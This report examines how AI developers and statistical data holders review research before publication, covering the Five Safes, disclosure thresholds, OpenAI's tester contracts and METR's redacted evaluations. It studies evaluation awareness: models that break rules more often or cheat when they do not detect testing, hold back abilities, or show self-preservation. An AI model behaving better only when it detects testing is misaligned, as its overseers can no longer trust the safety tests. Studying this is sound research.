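# Prepublication review by data holders and researchers' freedom to publish

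## Output checking, publication review and access to model weights

In prepublication review, a body that controls sensitive material reads research on that material before the researchers publish it. These data holders include statistical offices, hospitals, social media companies and AI developers. Researchers need their permission to study tax records, patient files, user logs or models, and it usually comes with conditions. Some data holders inspect results only to make sure that they reveal no protected information. Others ask for a right to comment on a manuscript, delay its publication or block it. Prepublication review has become a pressing issue in AI because developers increasingly rely on outsiders to test their models for dangerous abilities (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*), and the most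 thorough tests require access to the model weights, a developer's most valuable asset.

In a hypothetical case, a developer sells an AI model that does office work, and a university team gets permission to study the model's internals on the developer's computers. The team gives the model a thousand clerical tasks, each with a rule to follow, such as leaving the payroll file alone. The researchers find a pattern of internal activity that tracks whether the model detects that it is being tested. The model breaks the rule in 3% of tasks when the pattern is present, and in 15% when the researchers suppress the pattern and change nothing else. Their draft reports both figures, explains how to find and suppress the pattern, mentions some unpublished details of the model's design, and concludes that the developer's own safety tests probably make the model look better behaved than it is in real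 use. This unfavourable result could hurt the developer's reputation, sales or position in court, and the developer asks to see the paper.

Real findings of this kind exist, but they are mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) put Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempted it to cheat. Adding one line that told the model the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the share of runs with cheating from 34% to 7%. The same line had little effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% to 53%), and peralice calls the work, done in a couple of days, very tentative. At OpenAI, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found the reverse in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. All six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that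 it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for did change the results, whether or not the description was true. So a developer that disputed the invented paper might be either protecting its reputation or correct.

### Weights, and why questions and answers are not always enough

A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the model produces useful text. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's knowledge, ignore the developer's rules of use, and train the model further to remove its safeguards. When the model processes text, it uses the weights to compute further numbers, called activations, layer by layer. Researchers examine these activations when they look "inside" a model.

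Developers have good reason to guard all this. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a Google-supported study from a British defence think tank, list the ways in which outside access can go wrong, among them theft by states or competitors, tampering that affects every later user, and plain accident. One of their examples began as research access. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the whole model, weights included, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. (A locked weight file is not complete protection either. A rival can train its own model on another model's answers, a practice called distillation, with nothing more than the ability to ask questions.)

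Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, evaluators send questions and read answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals. White-box access gives evaluators access to the activations and lets them retrain the model. A developer can offer some of the deeper tools through a controlled interface without handing over the weights.

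Black-box access is enough to investigate many questions about a model. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model will help with a cyberattack can ask it to, though a refusal or a weak answer may hide an ability that deeper testing would bring out. Black-box access is less useful for studying something the model rarely puts into words. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed that awareness in 2.3% of interactions, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, by the policy institute IAPS.

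*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) measures the unspoken part in much the same way as the invented team. The researchers began with sixteen pairs of prompts. In one prompt of each pair they told the model it was talking to a real user, and in the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. At each layer they subtracted the evaluator activations from the real-user activations and averaged the differences to get a direction, v. Any new text x then gets a score, s(x) = a(x) · v, where a(x) is the model's activations at the last word fragment of the text. A high score means that the model's internal state resembles its state with a real user. In all six models tested, which had public weights, the score at the best layer separated ordinary conversations from benchmark questions with an AUROC above 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet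 at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness, and the internal score hardly predicted which answers would show it.

Detecting a signal in a model's activations does not show that the signal changes behaviour. To test that, researchers use steering, which means adding the signal's direction to the activations, or removing it, while the model is running. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, used a form of steering on Meta's Llama 3.3 and partly uncovered abilities that the model had been holding back. Without steering, a good result can be hard to interpret. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 showed signs of test awareness in 42.6% of cases, the highest rate in the sample, and scored only 12.7% on self-preserving behaviour. The model could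 have behaved well only because it recognised the test, but the researchers could not check this because they could not steer it. In the two models they did steer, suppressing awareness did not make the behaviour worse. They could not steer DeepSeek-R1 either, although anyone can download its weights, so having the weights is not always enough.

Developers can run these experiments on their own models whenever they like and choose what to publish. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Anthropic's Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built a tool that translates activations into readable sentences. They used it to find cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 treated a situation as a test without mentioning it. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic's safety documentation for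 Claude Mythos 5.2 flags such awareness in 43% of audit transcripts but offers little or no estimate of how much it changes the model's behaviour. The gap between 3% and 15% in the invented paper is an estimate of that change.

### Secure enclaves and the Five Safes

Holders of government records faced a similar problem two decades ago, when researchers needed detailed files that could not leave the building. Data holders usually solve it with a secure enclave, a controlled computing environment where researchers can analyse the files but cannot take them away. Many enclaves describe their rules through the Five Safes, a framework that grew out of a 2003 proposal at the UK's Office for National Statistics. *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework* (Green and Ritchie, 2023) describes five questions for the data holder: whether the project is an appropriate use of the data (safe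 projects), whether the researchers can be trusted (safe people), whether the environment prevents misuse (safe settings), whether the data are more detailed than the work requires (safe data), and whether the results could breach confidentiality (safe outputs). A holder can relax one control and tighten another to compensate. For example, a typical enclave can keep its data detailed because staff review every result by hand before it leaves.

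That last inspection is output checking, which has a narrow scope. At OpenSAFELY, a British platform for research on patient records, checkers look for any remaining risk that a result discloses patient information, according to its *Releasing research outputs from the Level 4 server*. They do not assess whether the result embarrasses the health service. Green and Ritchie wrote about statistical research in the public sector and set AI modelling aside as a different challenge, so applying the framework to model weights is an analogy that needs its own justification.

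### Five powers over a manuscript

Publication review can involve much more than output checking. A data holder may have one or more of five powers over a manuscript, and their effects on the invented paper would be very different.

**Checking for protected information.** The developer would remove the unpublished design details but keep the 3% and 15% figures and the conclusion. The instructions for suppressing the pattern are harder to classify, since they are both the team's method and a possible aid to misuse. Much depends on how the contract defines protected information. If the definition covers everything the team learned through its access, the 15% figure is itself protected, and a check that looked narrow can cover the whole paper.

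When a developer is entitled only to notice, the research team sends it a copy of the paper before publication and keeps to its own publication date. The developer can use the time to repeat the experiment, prepare a public response or start fixing the problem before customers ask about it, but it cannot change the text.

**Commenting.** The developer may tell the team what it thinks is wrong. It might argue that the model broke more rules because the intervention had damaged it generally, not because it had stopped registering the test. This would be a serious objection, since Heidari and colleagues found that strong steering can degrade a model's performance, and one of their models returned empty responses at some settings. The team would have to run a control experiment or soften its claim. If it still thought the developer was mistaken, it would publish anyway. The evaluation organisation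 METR (2026) describes a somewhat stronger version of this arrangement for its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit the text, and METR signed off on the final wording.

**Delaying.** The developer may now move the date. Ninety days might let it retrain the model before others learn how to suppress the pattern. Ninety days might also see the model replaced, after which the developer can say that the paper describes a product it no longer sells. AI findings do age quickly: four days after peralice had written about models that go on cheating when a test is obvious, Fable 5.2 came out and behaved differently. A delay with a fixed end costs the team time. One that the developer can renew indefinitely is a refusal under another name. (A notice period, as the term is normally used, combines several of these powers: the data holder has a fixed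 time to read and comment, and then the researcher may publish.)

A developer with an approval right, or veto, can stop the paper altogether, and it need not give reasons unless the contract requires them. It can also bargain. For example, it could agree to the paper only if the team drops the sentence about the developer's published safety tests. Readers would then see a technical result about activations, but not the inference the developer objected to.

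### The ground of a review and its force

When a developer asks to see a paper before publication, it normally gives a reason, such as protecting trade secrets, correcting mistakes or keeping a dangerous method out of circulation. It may also want to protect its reputation, though it says so less often. These grounds for a review are separate from the review's force, which is what happens when the researchers and the developer disagree. A contract can combine any ground with any force. For example, a developer that cites public safety might have only the right to comment, while one that cites only factual accuracy might hold a veto.

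Output checking shows why a review right must be judged by both the grounds on which a reviewer may object and the effect of an objection. A result that fails the check cannot leave the enclave, but this is tolerable to researchers because the checker may not object to what the result implies. Under a right to comment, the developer may object to anything, but an objection has no effect unless the team agrees. An unrestricted approval right lets the developer block publication on any grounds.

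Different grounds for objecting to publication also overlap in practice. Charnock and colleagues, discussing the security risks of deeper access, mention in a single sentence that sensitive findings could help adversaries if they leaked and could damage a developer's reputation if worrying behaviour became public. Both would harm the developer, but only the first is a security risk in the ordinary sense. A contract that let the developer block publication for "security" without defining the word might cover both. In the invented case, the developer could sincerely object on safety grounds to the passage on suppressing the pattern, while knowing that nobody outside could check the 15% without that passage.

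### Four positions and three questions

There are four main positions on what the developer should be allowed to do with the invented paper. Under the first, the developer may only do output checking, as in a statistical enclave. Under the second, the paper can't be published without the developer's approval. Under the third, the developer gets advance notice and a fixed delay but no veto, as in coordinated disclosure in computer security, where a researcher tells a vendor about a flaw and publishes after an agreed or fixed time. Under the fourth, an independent body decides on disputed passages.

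They disagree on three questions. Do review rights in practice suppress unfavourable results, or make the published ones harder to believe? Can someone remove secret or dangerous detail from a paper such as this one and leave the finding intact? Would developers keep granting access to weights if they could not control what came of it, or would the law have to make them?

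## The case for checking outputs only for protected information

The people who run statistical enclaves have had about two decades to decide what a data holder needs to check before results leave, and they recommend a narrow check. *Setting up output checking processes* (Green, Kendal and colleagues, 2024) advises data services to "check only for disclosure risk, not statistical quality". A checker who spots a mistake may mention it, but the researcher is free to ignore the comment, because "the ultimate choice of what to publish is the researchers'".

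The argument is that a data holder who shares confidential information is entitled to keep it confidential, but has no such claim on what researchers learn while they have access to it. Checking only for protected information also has a practical advantage over a general right of review, because other people can verify whether a checker's objection is correct.

### Minimum counts, subtraction and dominance

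Statistical disclosure control techniques keep published statistics from revealing something about identifiable people or organisations. The simplest is a minimum count. If a table shows that one person in a village has a rare disease, the neighbours may well know who it is, so checkers hold back any count below a threshold.

The Secure Research Service, the enclave of the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS), uses a default threshold of 10. According to the Department for Education's *Statistical Disclosure Control Policy for DfE data* (2026), this is high enough to protect people in many kinds of dataset and easy for staff to check. The threshold is a convention, and a dataset's owner can ask for it to be higher or lower. OpenSAFELY's *Updated disclosure control guidance* (2023) raised that platform's threshold to 7 and also required researchers to round their counts.

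A threshold alone is not enough, because readers can subtract. Suppose that researchers compare two hospitals' results for the same heart operation, and their draft contains these figures:

| Figure in the draft | Value | Checker's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A: patients, deaths, death rate | 400, 24, 6% | Release |
| Hospital B: patients, deaths, death rate | 500, 60, 12% | Release |
| Hospital B: emergency patients | 62 | Release |
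| Hospital B: emergency patients without HIV | 58 | Withhold |

Every count is above 10, but subtracting 58 from 62 reveals that four emergency patients at hospital B had HIV, and a colleague or relative might be able to guess who they were. The checker withholds the 58 so that readers can't work out the 4.

The researchers could instead keep the 58 and change the total, since the Department for Education tells researchers to make totals equal the sum of the figures that remain. They could also round the figures. In education data linked to university records, researchers must round all counts of people to the nearest 5, so 62 and 58 both become 60, and the reader can't tell whether the small group has four members or none.

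The checker has no rule to apply to a finding that patients at hospital B died at twice the rate of those at hospital A, even though the finding could end a chief executive's career.

Minimum counts work less well for money and other quantities. Suppose twelve firms in a district have combined sales of £100 million, of which the largest firm has £85 million and its nearest rival £10 million. Twelve firms are enough to meet the minimum count, but the rival can subtract its own sales from the total and conclude that the largest firm sells at most £90 million, which is within 6% of the true figure. A dominance rule prevents this by blocking any total in which one or two contributors account for more than a set share. Green and colleagues note that some data providers don't mind about certain rules, and that when services leave out a rule, it is typically the dominance rule.

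Much of what researchers want to publish passes easily. The Department for Education releases regression results if the model has more than 10 degrees of freedom (roughly, the number of observations minus the number of quantities estimated) and successive regressions differ by at least 10 observations. The second condition addresses the subtraction problem. Checkers look more closely at the highest and lowest values because these often belong to a single person.

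A disclosure rule can remove a striking result, which is a problem for anyone worried about censorship. For example, researchers usually have to suppress a table cell showing 100%. If all forty pupils in a group have a criminal record, anyone who knows that a boy was in the group knows that he has a record, however large the group is. But the rule would equally remove the finding that all forty pupils had passed their exams, so a department could not use it to suppress only bad news.

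### Fixed rules and judgement

Some services treat the threshold as final, and others let researchers argue that a particular small number is harmless. Specialists call these approaches rules-based and principles-based checking. According to the online guide *Quantitative Data*, producers of official statistics generally use fixed rules, while research environments more often use principles.

A higher threshold stops more revealing figures, but it also blocks many harmless ones. If researchers can ask for exceptions, the service can set a cautious threshold and relax it where there is good reason. Green and colleagues favour this, partly because services with supposedly fixed rules make exceptions anyway without explaining their grounds, which may lead to unequal treatment of researchers.

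Letting checkers use judgement brings back some of the risk that narrow checking was meant to remove. A checker deciding on an exception considers the output's importance as well as its safety, so one who disliked a finding could call it unimportant. Green and colleagues considered whether checkers might favour some users over others, found little evidence of it, and thought better training was the right remedy. Their evidence comes from practitioners' experience, so it can't rule the problem out. Still, the researchers in the hospital example could publish the two death rates without an exception and would need one only for the four patients.

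### From request to release

To get the hypothetical hospital table out of the ONS enclave, the researchers would first apply the disclosure rules, because ONS (2026) makes researchers responsible for using methods that produce safe outputs. They would then send the table to the service's statistical support team with a request form.

The officers check whether each output protects the people in the data and fits the project's approved aims, according to *New process at the ONS aims to speed up output clearance* (2024), an article by ADR UK, a partnership that promotes research on administrative records. Green and colleagues recommend that one person check every output and a second person check those the first has passed.

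They are sceptical about checking the aims. They know of two cases in which researchers asked for results outside their project's scope, and in both the subject was obviously different from the one in the proposal. In less obvious cases, they doubt that a checker could win the argument. A study of low pay, for example, might reasonably lead to statistics on commuting, housing or social security. They suggest that services ask researchers to confirm that the work is in scope and do no further checks on this. That also seems right because checking the aims is easier to misuse than the other check, since only it requires the officer to consider the subject of the research.

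The wait is usually short. In an undated newsletter, ONS told users to expect an answer in five working days. If the team had a query, the five days started again once the researcher replied, so a table queried on the fifth day could take ten. Getting into the enclave takes much longer. In the year to September 2026, half of all project applications to the ONS service took more than 50 working days to approve, including the time researchers spent answering questions.

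Green and colleagues warn against generous time limits. In their example, a service deals with 85% of requests in one day and answers the other 15% within three, which gives an average of

0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 3 = 1.3 days.

Such a service could promise researchers an answer in three days. If it set a much longer deadline "just in case", they expect its actual response times would lengthen to match.

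If the checker refuses a table, the researcher usually rounds or removes the offending figure and sends the table back. A researcher who thinks the figure is safe and necessary can ask for an exception. ONS's *Research Excellence Awards 2022* (2022), another newsletter to users, announced a new form that required a fuller justification for such requests. For education data, the researcher must write to the Department for Education to explain how the public can be sure that the small number identifies nobody and why it is essential to the research.

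The department then decides whether to allow the exception. This is a weakness, because the department has an interest in the outcome and the policy offers no outside appeal. But the dispute is about a small count, and the department has no say at this stage over the rest of the paper.

### Whether staff may object to a conclusion

The published rules of three British services give checkers no power to refuse a result because of what it implies. Staff at the Secure Research Service check outputs "to ensure they cannot identify data subjects", according to the ONS access policy. OpenSAFELY's *permitted outputs policy* lets researchers take out only aggregated data with small numbers suppressed, and nothing that could identify a patient, doctor, general practice or local authority. Northern Ireland's Honest Broker Service for health records rejects outputs that break its disclosure rules or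 that staff can't easily understand, and the researcher then corrects and resubmits them (HBS, 2026). The requirement that outputs be easy to understand is vague, but researchers can meet it by labelling their tables better.

Researchers who use school records linked to Ministry of Justice data must show both ministries their publications beforehand. The terms let them publish all findings "without interference", except where interference is needed to ensure that they keep to the agreement and the law.

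A broad definition of protected information can still do a lot of harm. Much government data reaches researchers through the Digital Economy Act 2017, which lets public bodies share records with accredited researchers once someone has removed the names. For data shared under the Act, the Department for Education treats schools, universities and charities as individuals, and researchers must not identify them. OpenSAFELY's rule on general practices has a similar effect. If a service protected hospitals in the same way, the finding in the worked example would appear as a comparison of "hospital A" with "hospital B". A health economist could still use that comparison, but it would be little help to someone about to have a heart operation.

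An AI developer could also check outputs only for protected information. But if the contract protected the developer's own identity, a paper could report that safety tests make a company's model look better behaved than it is without customers learning which company. The case for this kind of checking therefore depends on keeping the list of protected information narrow. In statistics, the list mainly protects people who never agreed to take part in the study, whereas a company that invites researchers to test its product has agreed to be studied.

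Some data owners also keep powers unrelated to disclosure. The catalogue for the ONS service lists "Publication output approval required" as a condition that a dataset may carry. The Department for Education requires researchers to get its consent before they publish work using data that it shares under its own legislation, unless the agreed use already covers publication. It also forbids researchers from using exam results from 2020 and 2021 to hold schools to account, because it had promised schools that nobody would use the results that way.

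A defender of output checking can accept all this and say that these powers are separate from it and need their own justification. The ban on using pandemic exam results is easier to defend because the department announced it in advance and it applies to good and bad schools alike. A consent clause, by contrast, lets the department decide after it has seen the researchers' findings.

### A duty to publish

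British rules go beyond protecting researchers' freedom to publish and require them to do so. The UK Statistics Authority, which oversees official statistics, must accredit each person and project using data under the research powers of the Digital Economy Act. Its *Research Code of Practice and Accreditation Criteria* (2018) requires researchers to make "all results or outcomes" openly available at the end of a project, in a form likely to last. A department that tried to suppress an embarrassing result would therefore be asking researchers to break a condition of their access.

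Under the state's written rules, a project that uses its data must also serve the public interest, and challenging official statistics is one accepted way to do so.

The duty has gaps. The 2018 code sets no deadline, and it excludes public authorities that provide health services or adult social care, so it would not have covered the two hospitals. ONS also describes the duty inconsistently. A page for users of the ONS service says that accredited researchers must make their outputs openly available, while the access policy merely "encourages researchers to publish their results where they can". The Authority may withdraw accreditation from researchers who disregard the code, but this would matter much less to researchers who planned no further projects.

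The UK Statistics Authority's consultation *Digital Economy Act 2017* (2026), which closed on 23 October, proposes revised criteria that require publication "within a reasonable timeframe". They would also let the Authority, in exceptional circumstances, agree to a later date or to the omission of details that would "jeopardise the research's contributions to the public interest". That test is loose, and a department could try to use it to withhold a good deal. However, the Authority would make the decision, and the reasons would go on a public register, so readers would know that something was missing and how the omission was justified.

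By the UK Statistics Authority's count, the scheme has accredited more than 6,400 researchers and nearly 1,300 projects, in 12 secure environments. Public bodies have kept sharing detailed records under rules that oblige researchers to publish what they find. However, these are public bodies, and Parliament passed the Act to get the data used.

### Keeping checkers away from the findings

Green and colleagues report that people often mistake output checking for quality control, and that government departments are especially likely to do so because they may be sensitive about results or about comments on their work. Some practitioners see a benefit in checking quality, since careless statistics can be a sign of careless data handling and a junior researcher may be glad of the help. Others think that researchers take less care when they know somebody else will look for mistakes, though Green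 and colleagues say the evidence for this is anecdotal. A better argument against checking quality is that training in how to find revealing cells in a table does not qualify a person to referee a paper on heart surgery.

When a data provider asks to see results first, the guide advises the service to find out whether the provider is worried about confidentiality, improper use of the data, or "concerning findings". If the worry is confidentiality, the service should ask where its own checks fall short. If the provider says it knows something secret that the checkers don't, the checkers should get training in it. These questions make it harder for a provider to cite confidentiality when it has another reason. A provider with a real concern can explain it, and once the service has dealt with it, the provider no longer needs to read the paper.

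Green and colleagues recommend that researchers submit their statistics for checking but not their papers. This is the most effective way to separate disclosure checks from review of the findings, and it takes the least effort. An officer who receives only a table of counts never sees the paragraph in which the researchers conclude that a minister's programme failed. However, researchers often leave out information that the officer needs, such as the unweighted counts behind a weighted average. A paper's prose can also contain a disclosure, such as a remark about an unusual patient, that a check of the tables alone would miss.

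Software could take the separation further. A tool called SACRO checks each statistic against the rules as the researcher produces it, and marks it as acceptable or not. A reviewer's worries about their career can't affect an automated test of whether 4 is less than 10. In 2024, however, such tools were not yet in regular use, and a human still had to decide on exceptions.

Even a checker with no stake in the findings has a reason to be too strict. If data leaks, people will ask who approved the output, but hardly anyone notices when a harmless table is withheld. Green and colleagues acknowledge that checkers may overprotect data for this sort of reason, and they expect outside data providers to be even more defensive. Checkers who also had a stake in the findings would refuse more often, and nobody could tell whether they refused out of caution or embarrassment.

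### Objections

Checkers miss some protected information and block some safe outputs, and it is hard to say how often. Green and colleagues judge the risk from genuine research outputs to be very low and see no sign so far that checking blocks much useful work. They base this on the literature, their own experience and meetings with practitioners, including one attended by 20 people from 15 organisations. These are informed opinions from people who believe in the system, and they can't replace measured error rates.

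Wrongly blocking a safe table is usually easier to remedy than publishing a patient's diagnosis. The researcher can round the figures, combine two groups or ask for an exception, and the finding usually survives, whereas nobody can make a published diagnosis private again. This difference supports using a second checker and a cautious threshold. It does not give the data holder a reason to read the conclusions, because reading them would not help a checker notice that two counts, 62 and 58, differ by only 4.

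**Results can hurt people without identifying anyone.** Suppose a study finds that refugees from one country have a high rate of tuberculosis. Every count is in the thousands, and every table cell passes the disclosure check. Employers and landlords may still treat all refugees from that country worse. Output checkers have no rule against such results, and if disclosure is the only permitted objection, nobody else can object at that stage either.

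In the statistical world, the answer is to raise ethical concerns earlier. The 2018 criteria require a project to meet ethical standards before it gets any data, and under the draft revision, researchers would also be asked how they plan to reduce foreseeable harm. No results exist at that stage, so an official can't use ethics as a pretext to block a particular one. But researchers do find things they didn't expect, and an approval given two years earlier is little help then. The method for suppressing the pattern in the invented AI paper raises the same difficulty, since it could aid misuse without identifying anyone or revealing a trade secret.

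**A statistical office has less to lose than a company.** The national statistician won't lose their job if researchers show that a hospital has a high death rate, but an AI developer may lose customers and face lawsuits if they show that its model breaks rules when nothing indicates that it is being tested. On this view, output checking works in government because the people who do it don't much care what the results are, which would never be true of a developer.

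Ministers do mind about bad results, and Green and colleagues wrote their advice on data providers with sensitive departments in mind. The British system partly separates the people who mind from the people who check. The Department for Education owns the school records, but ONS staff inspect the tables. The separation is incomplete because the department rules on exceptions and ONS also holds data of its own. The case for separation is stronger when the data holder has a larger stake in the findings, so a developer with a great deal to lose from a paper should not decide alone whether a sentence in it is "confidential".

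The harder part of the objection is that an outside checker may not know enough to review some papers. An outside checker can learn to apply a threshold of 10 in a few days, but there is no equivalent number for a paper on how a language model works internally. ONS does not let researchers take trained machine-learning models out of its enclave at all. Somebody would have to judge whether a description of a model's activations reveals how the developer built it, and the people best able to judge that work for the developer.

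## The case for the developer's approval before publication

AI developers propose to address the shortage of qualified outsiders by having their own staff read each paper before publication, with the power to block it. OpenAI has this power over some of the outside groups that test its models. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company reviews and approves their publications "to ensure both confidentiality and factual accuracy".

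### The developers' reasons

A trade secret is information that is valuable to a company because its competitors don't have it. If researchers published one in breach of a confidentiality agreement, the developer could sue them, but a university or charity could rarely pay for the loss of a lead over rivals, and a court couldn't make the information secret again. Developers therefore want to stop a disclosure before it happens.

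Writing to a House of Commons committee on Anthropic's behalf, White (2026) said in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that material was removed from a METR report because it was "highly commercially sensitive" and could "accelerate other AI developers". The METR report was about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. White accepted that removing the material makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

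The worry about accelerating rivals is partly a safety argument, since a developer may sincerely believe that their faster progress would be dangerous. An outsider can't easily tell that belief from a wish to stay ahead. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day that the reasoning reinforced concerns about companies putting competition before public safety. He also asked for the full report in confidence, which would keep the material from rivals while letting someone other than METR and Anthropic check it.

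Security is a separate reason for requiring approval. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information about the company's safety work could help malicious actors. Outside authors may not recognise such information. For example, a sentence listing the kinds of misbehaviour a monitoring system catches may look harmless, but an attacker can use it to work out what the system misses.

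Developers also know things about their models that affect the accuracy of research on them. In November 2025, METR spent two weeks evaluating GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for programming. Eight days in, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the version under test. METR reports that it obtained all its results for the final version after the warning. Without the warning, METR might have unknowingly published wrong figures. But OpenAI didn't need a veto to give this warning, which came two days before it received a draft of the report.

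One reason for requiring approval is that developers can share more with testers when they control what is published. OpenAI gives some testers versions of its models with fewer safeguards, and lets some read a model's chain of thought, the text in which the model reasons before it answers. METR, which has often received such material from developers, agrees that it is valuable for them to be able to share technical details in confidence.

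Suppose that a developer thinks it would gain £1 million, through better testing and more public trust, by showing evaluators an unpublished training method. If the method became public, the developer would lose £50 million. If it puts the chance of that at 5%, its expected loss is

0.05 × £50 million = £2.5 million,

and it keeps the method to itself. If an approval right cuts the chance to 1%, the expected loss is £0.5 million and the evaluators get to see the method.

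However, a right to remove the training method from the paper would reduce the risk of disclosing it as much as a general veto would. A veto would also let the developer block the paper's other contents, including its conclusions. A developer that refuses to share the method without a veto, even when offered a right of redaction, is therefore seeking to block unfavourable results as well as protect its secrets.

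*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, a body of leading AI developers, recommends that outside assessors receive "only the minimum information necessary", keep to confidentiality agreements, exercise independent judgement and report their results comprehensively. It treats weights and training data as intellectual property that needs protection, but it does not recommend giving developers a right to approve what assessors write. It lists protocols for sharing findings among the things that developers, assessors and policymakers still have to work out.

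### OpenAI's contract terms

OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements with outside testers. The tester is called a "Supplier" in some places and a "Researcher" in another, so the excerpts probably come from more than one contract. A particular tester may therefore not benefit from every provision.

The clause on research publications lets testers use their work in academic publications if the use is not commercial, if it discloses none of OpenAI's confidential information without advance written permission, and if they submit the work to OpenAI "for review and approval in writing prior to any publication or disclosure". Since all three conditions apply, a paper that contains nothing confidential still needs approval.

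The excerpt sets no deadline for OpenAI to respond and does not limit its grounds for refusal. If OpenAI doesn't reply, the tester can't publish. OpenAI says elsewhere on the same page that it reviews papers for confidentiality and accuracy, but the clause does not limit the review to those purposes.

The same clause defines confidential information to include non-public models "and outputs thereof", as well as anything the tester creates or discovers by using those models. If an unreleased model helps a tester with a cyberattack, both the model's answer and the discovery that it helped are confidential. If a statistical enclave used this definition, a hospital's death rate that a researcher calculated from confidential records would itself be confidential.

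A second excerpt defines confidential information even more broadly, covering all the tester's work product, whether or not the model is public, and the terms of the agreement itself. A tester bound by these terms might need permission to tell readers that OpenAI had a right to approve the paper. OpenAI evidently doesn't always insist on this secrecy, because METR has disclosed the approval requirement at the top of its reports.

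The third excerpt is less restrictive for researchers. Their duty of confidentiality ends two years after they receive the information, except that trade secrets stay covered for as long as they remain secret. The duty also does not apply to information that researchers already had, received legitimately from someone else or developed independently.

If the team in the invented case received its access in January 2027, it could have to wait until January 2029, and AI findings become outdated much faster than that. Waiting might not even be enough if the contract also contained the publication clause, which requires approval even for material that is not confidential.

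The most useful provision for researchers is an exemption in the third excerpt. It lets them publish, without written approval, information from non-commercial research on a version that OpenAI has made "generally available to the public". It expressly excludes results from versions that OpenAI never released to the public.

### "Released to the general public"

Under the publication clause, a model is non-public if OpenAI has not released it "to the general public" by the proposed publication date. OpenAI has published the weights of some models, such as gpt-oss, but offers its main models only as a service. Does offering a model as a service count as releasing it to the general public?

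The natural reading is that a model has been released once anybody can sign up to use it, since people usually use the word that way. METR seems to have understood its arrangement with OpenAI this way, as it considered itself free to publish the parts of the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation that depended only on "access that is now public". Nobody can have intended release to require public weights, because then the answers that millions of people get from ChatGPT would be outputs of a non-public model.

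But selling access to a model releases only the version that customers use. The definition covers "versions and snapshots", so an early version, or one whose safeguards the developer has removed for testing, remains non-public after the final version goes on sale. Results from such versions easily end up in a report. Of the 31 reasoning transcripts that METR analysed from one set of AI research tasks, 11 came from an early version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. That version also produced three of the five attempts at each of two long programming projects. Under a contract with this definition, OpenAI could have treated all of this as confidential even after the model's launch.

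The definition also makes publication depend on the developer's commercial decisions. If testers find a model alarming and the developer launches it anyway, at least some of their results are no longer confidential. If the developer cancels the launch and uses the model only internally, the results stay confidential, although the public may still have good reason to know that such a model exists.

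Research on weights is harder to classify than questions and answers. Here is how the definition might apply to the invented paper about a model for office work:

| Part of the paper | If a public service counts as release | If only public weights count |
|---|---|---|
| The 3% figure, from the unaltered model | Probably not confidential, since customers could run the same tasks | Confidential |
| The 15% figure, with the pattern suppressed | Open to dispute | Confidential |
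| Instructions for suppressing the pattern | Probably confidential, since customers can't see activations | Confidential |
| Unpublished details of the design | Confidential | Confidential |
| The conclusion about the developer's safety tests | Depends on the 15% figure | Confidential |

The dispute over the 15% figure would be about what counts as a version of the model. The team suppressed a pattern of activity while the model was running but did not change its weights, so it could say that it had studied the model on sale. The developer could reply that no customer can buy the model with that activity suppressed. Both readings are reasonable, and the paper's main finding depends on which one is accepted.

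### METR's reports on OpenAI's models

OpenAI has used its approval right less strictly than these terms would allow. In the summer of 2025, METR evaluated whether GPT-5, or models soon to follow, could lead to a catastrophic loss of human control. Testing alone could not settle this, so METR also asked OpenAI a list of questions, which it called an assurance checklist. METR reported in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that the answers made it more confident that its measurements were not misleading.

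Sato, a METR staff member, later said that METR's redactions to the public report covered details and specific language from the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report it had sent to OpenAI. He added that the redactions had not affected METR's conclusions or tone, and that this kind of review was reasonable for such a report.

The checklist is the most significant of the three. A company that says it knows of no evidence that its model is hiding abilities gives less assurance than one that says it searched thoroughly and found none. METR could see which kind of answer it had received, but readers had to rely on METR's opinion of it.

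For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR published a summary of OpenAI's assurances, which METR had not independently verified. OpenAI stated, for example, that it had put no direct pressure on the model during training to hide misaligned reasoning. On one point, METR disclosed only that OpenAI had shared confidential information about METR's assumptions.

METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, based on how many hours the task would take a skilled human. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of about 2 hours 42 minutes. METR projected that OpenAI's models would reach at most 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It was confident that they would stay below 20 hours, which it considered too low for the catastrophes it was studying.

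The projection depended partly on how long OpenAI might have been using similar models privately. Before OpenAI told it anything, METR had assumed 60 days. The confidential information then made METR more confident in the 20-hour limit. A developer has an understandable reason to keep its internal schedule secret, but here the schedule was also evidence that its models were safe.

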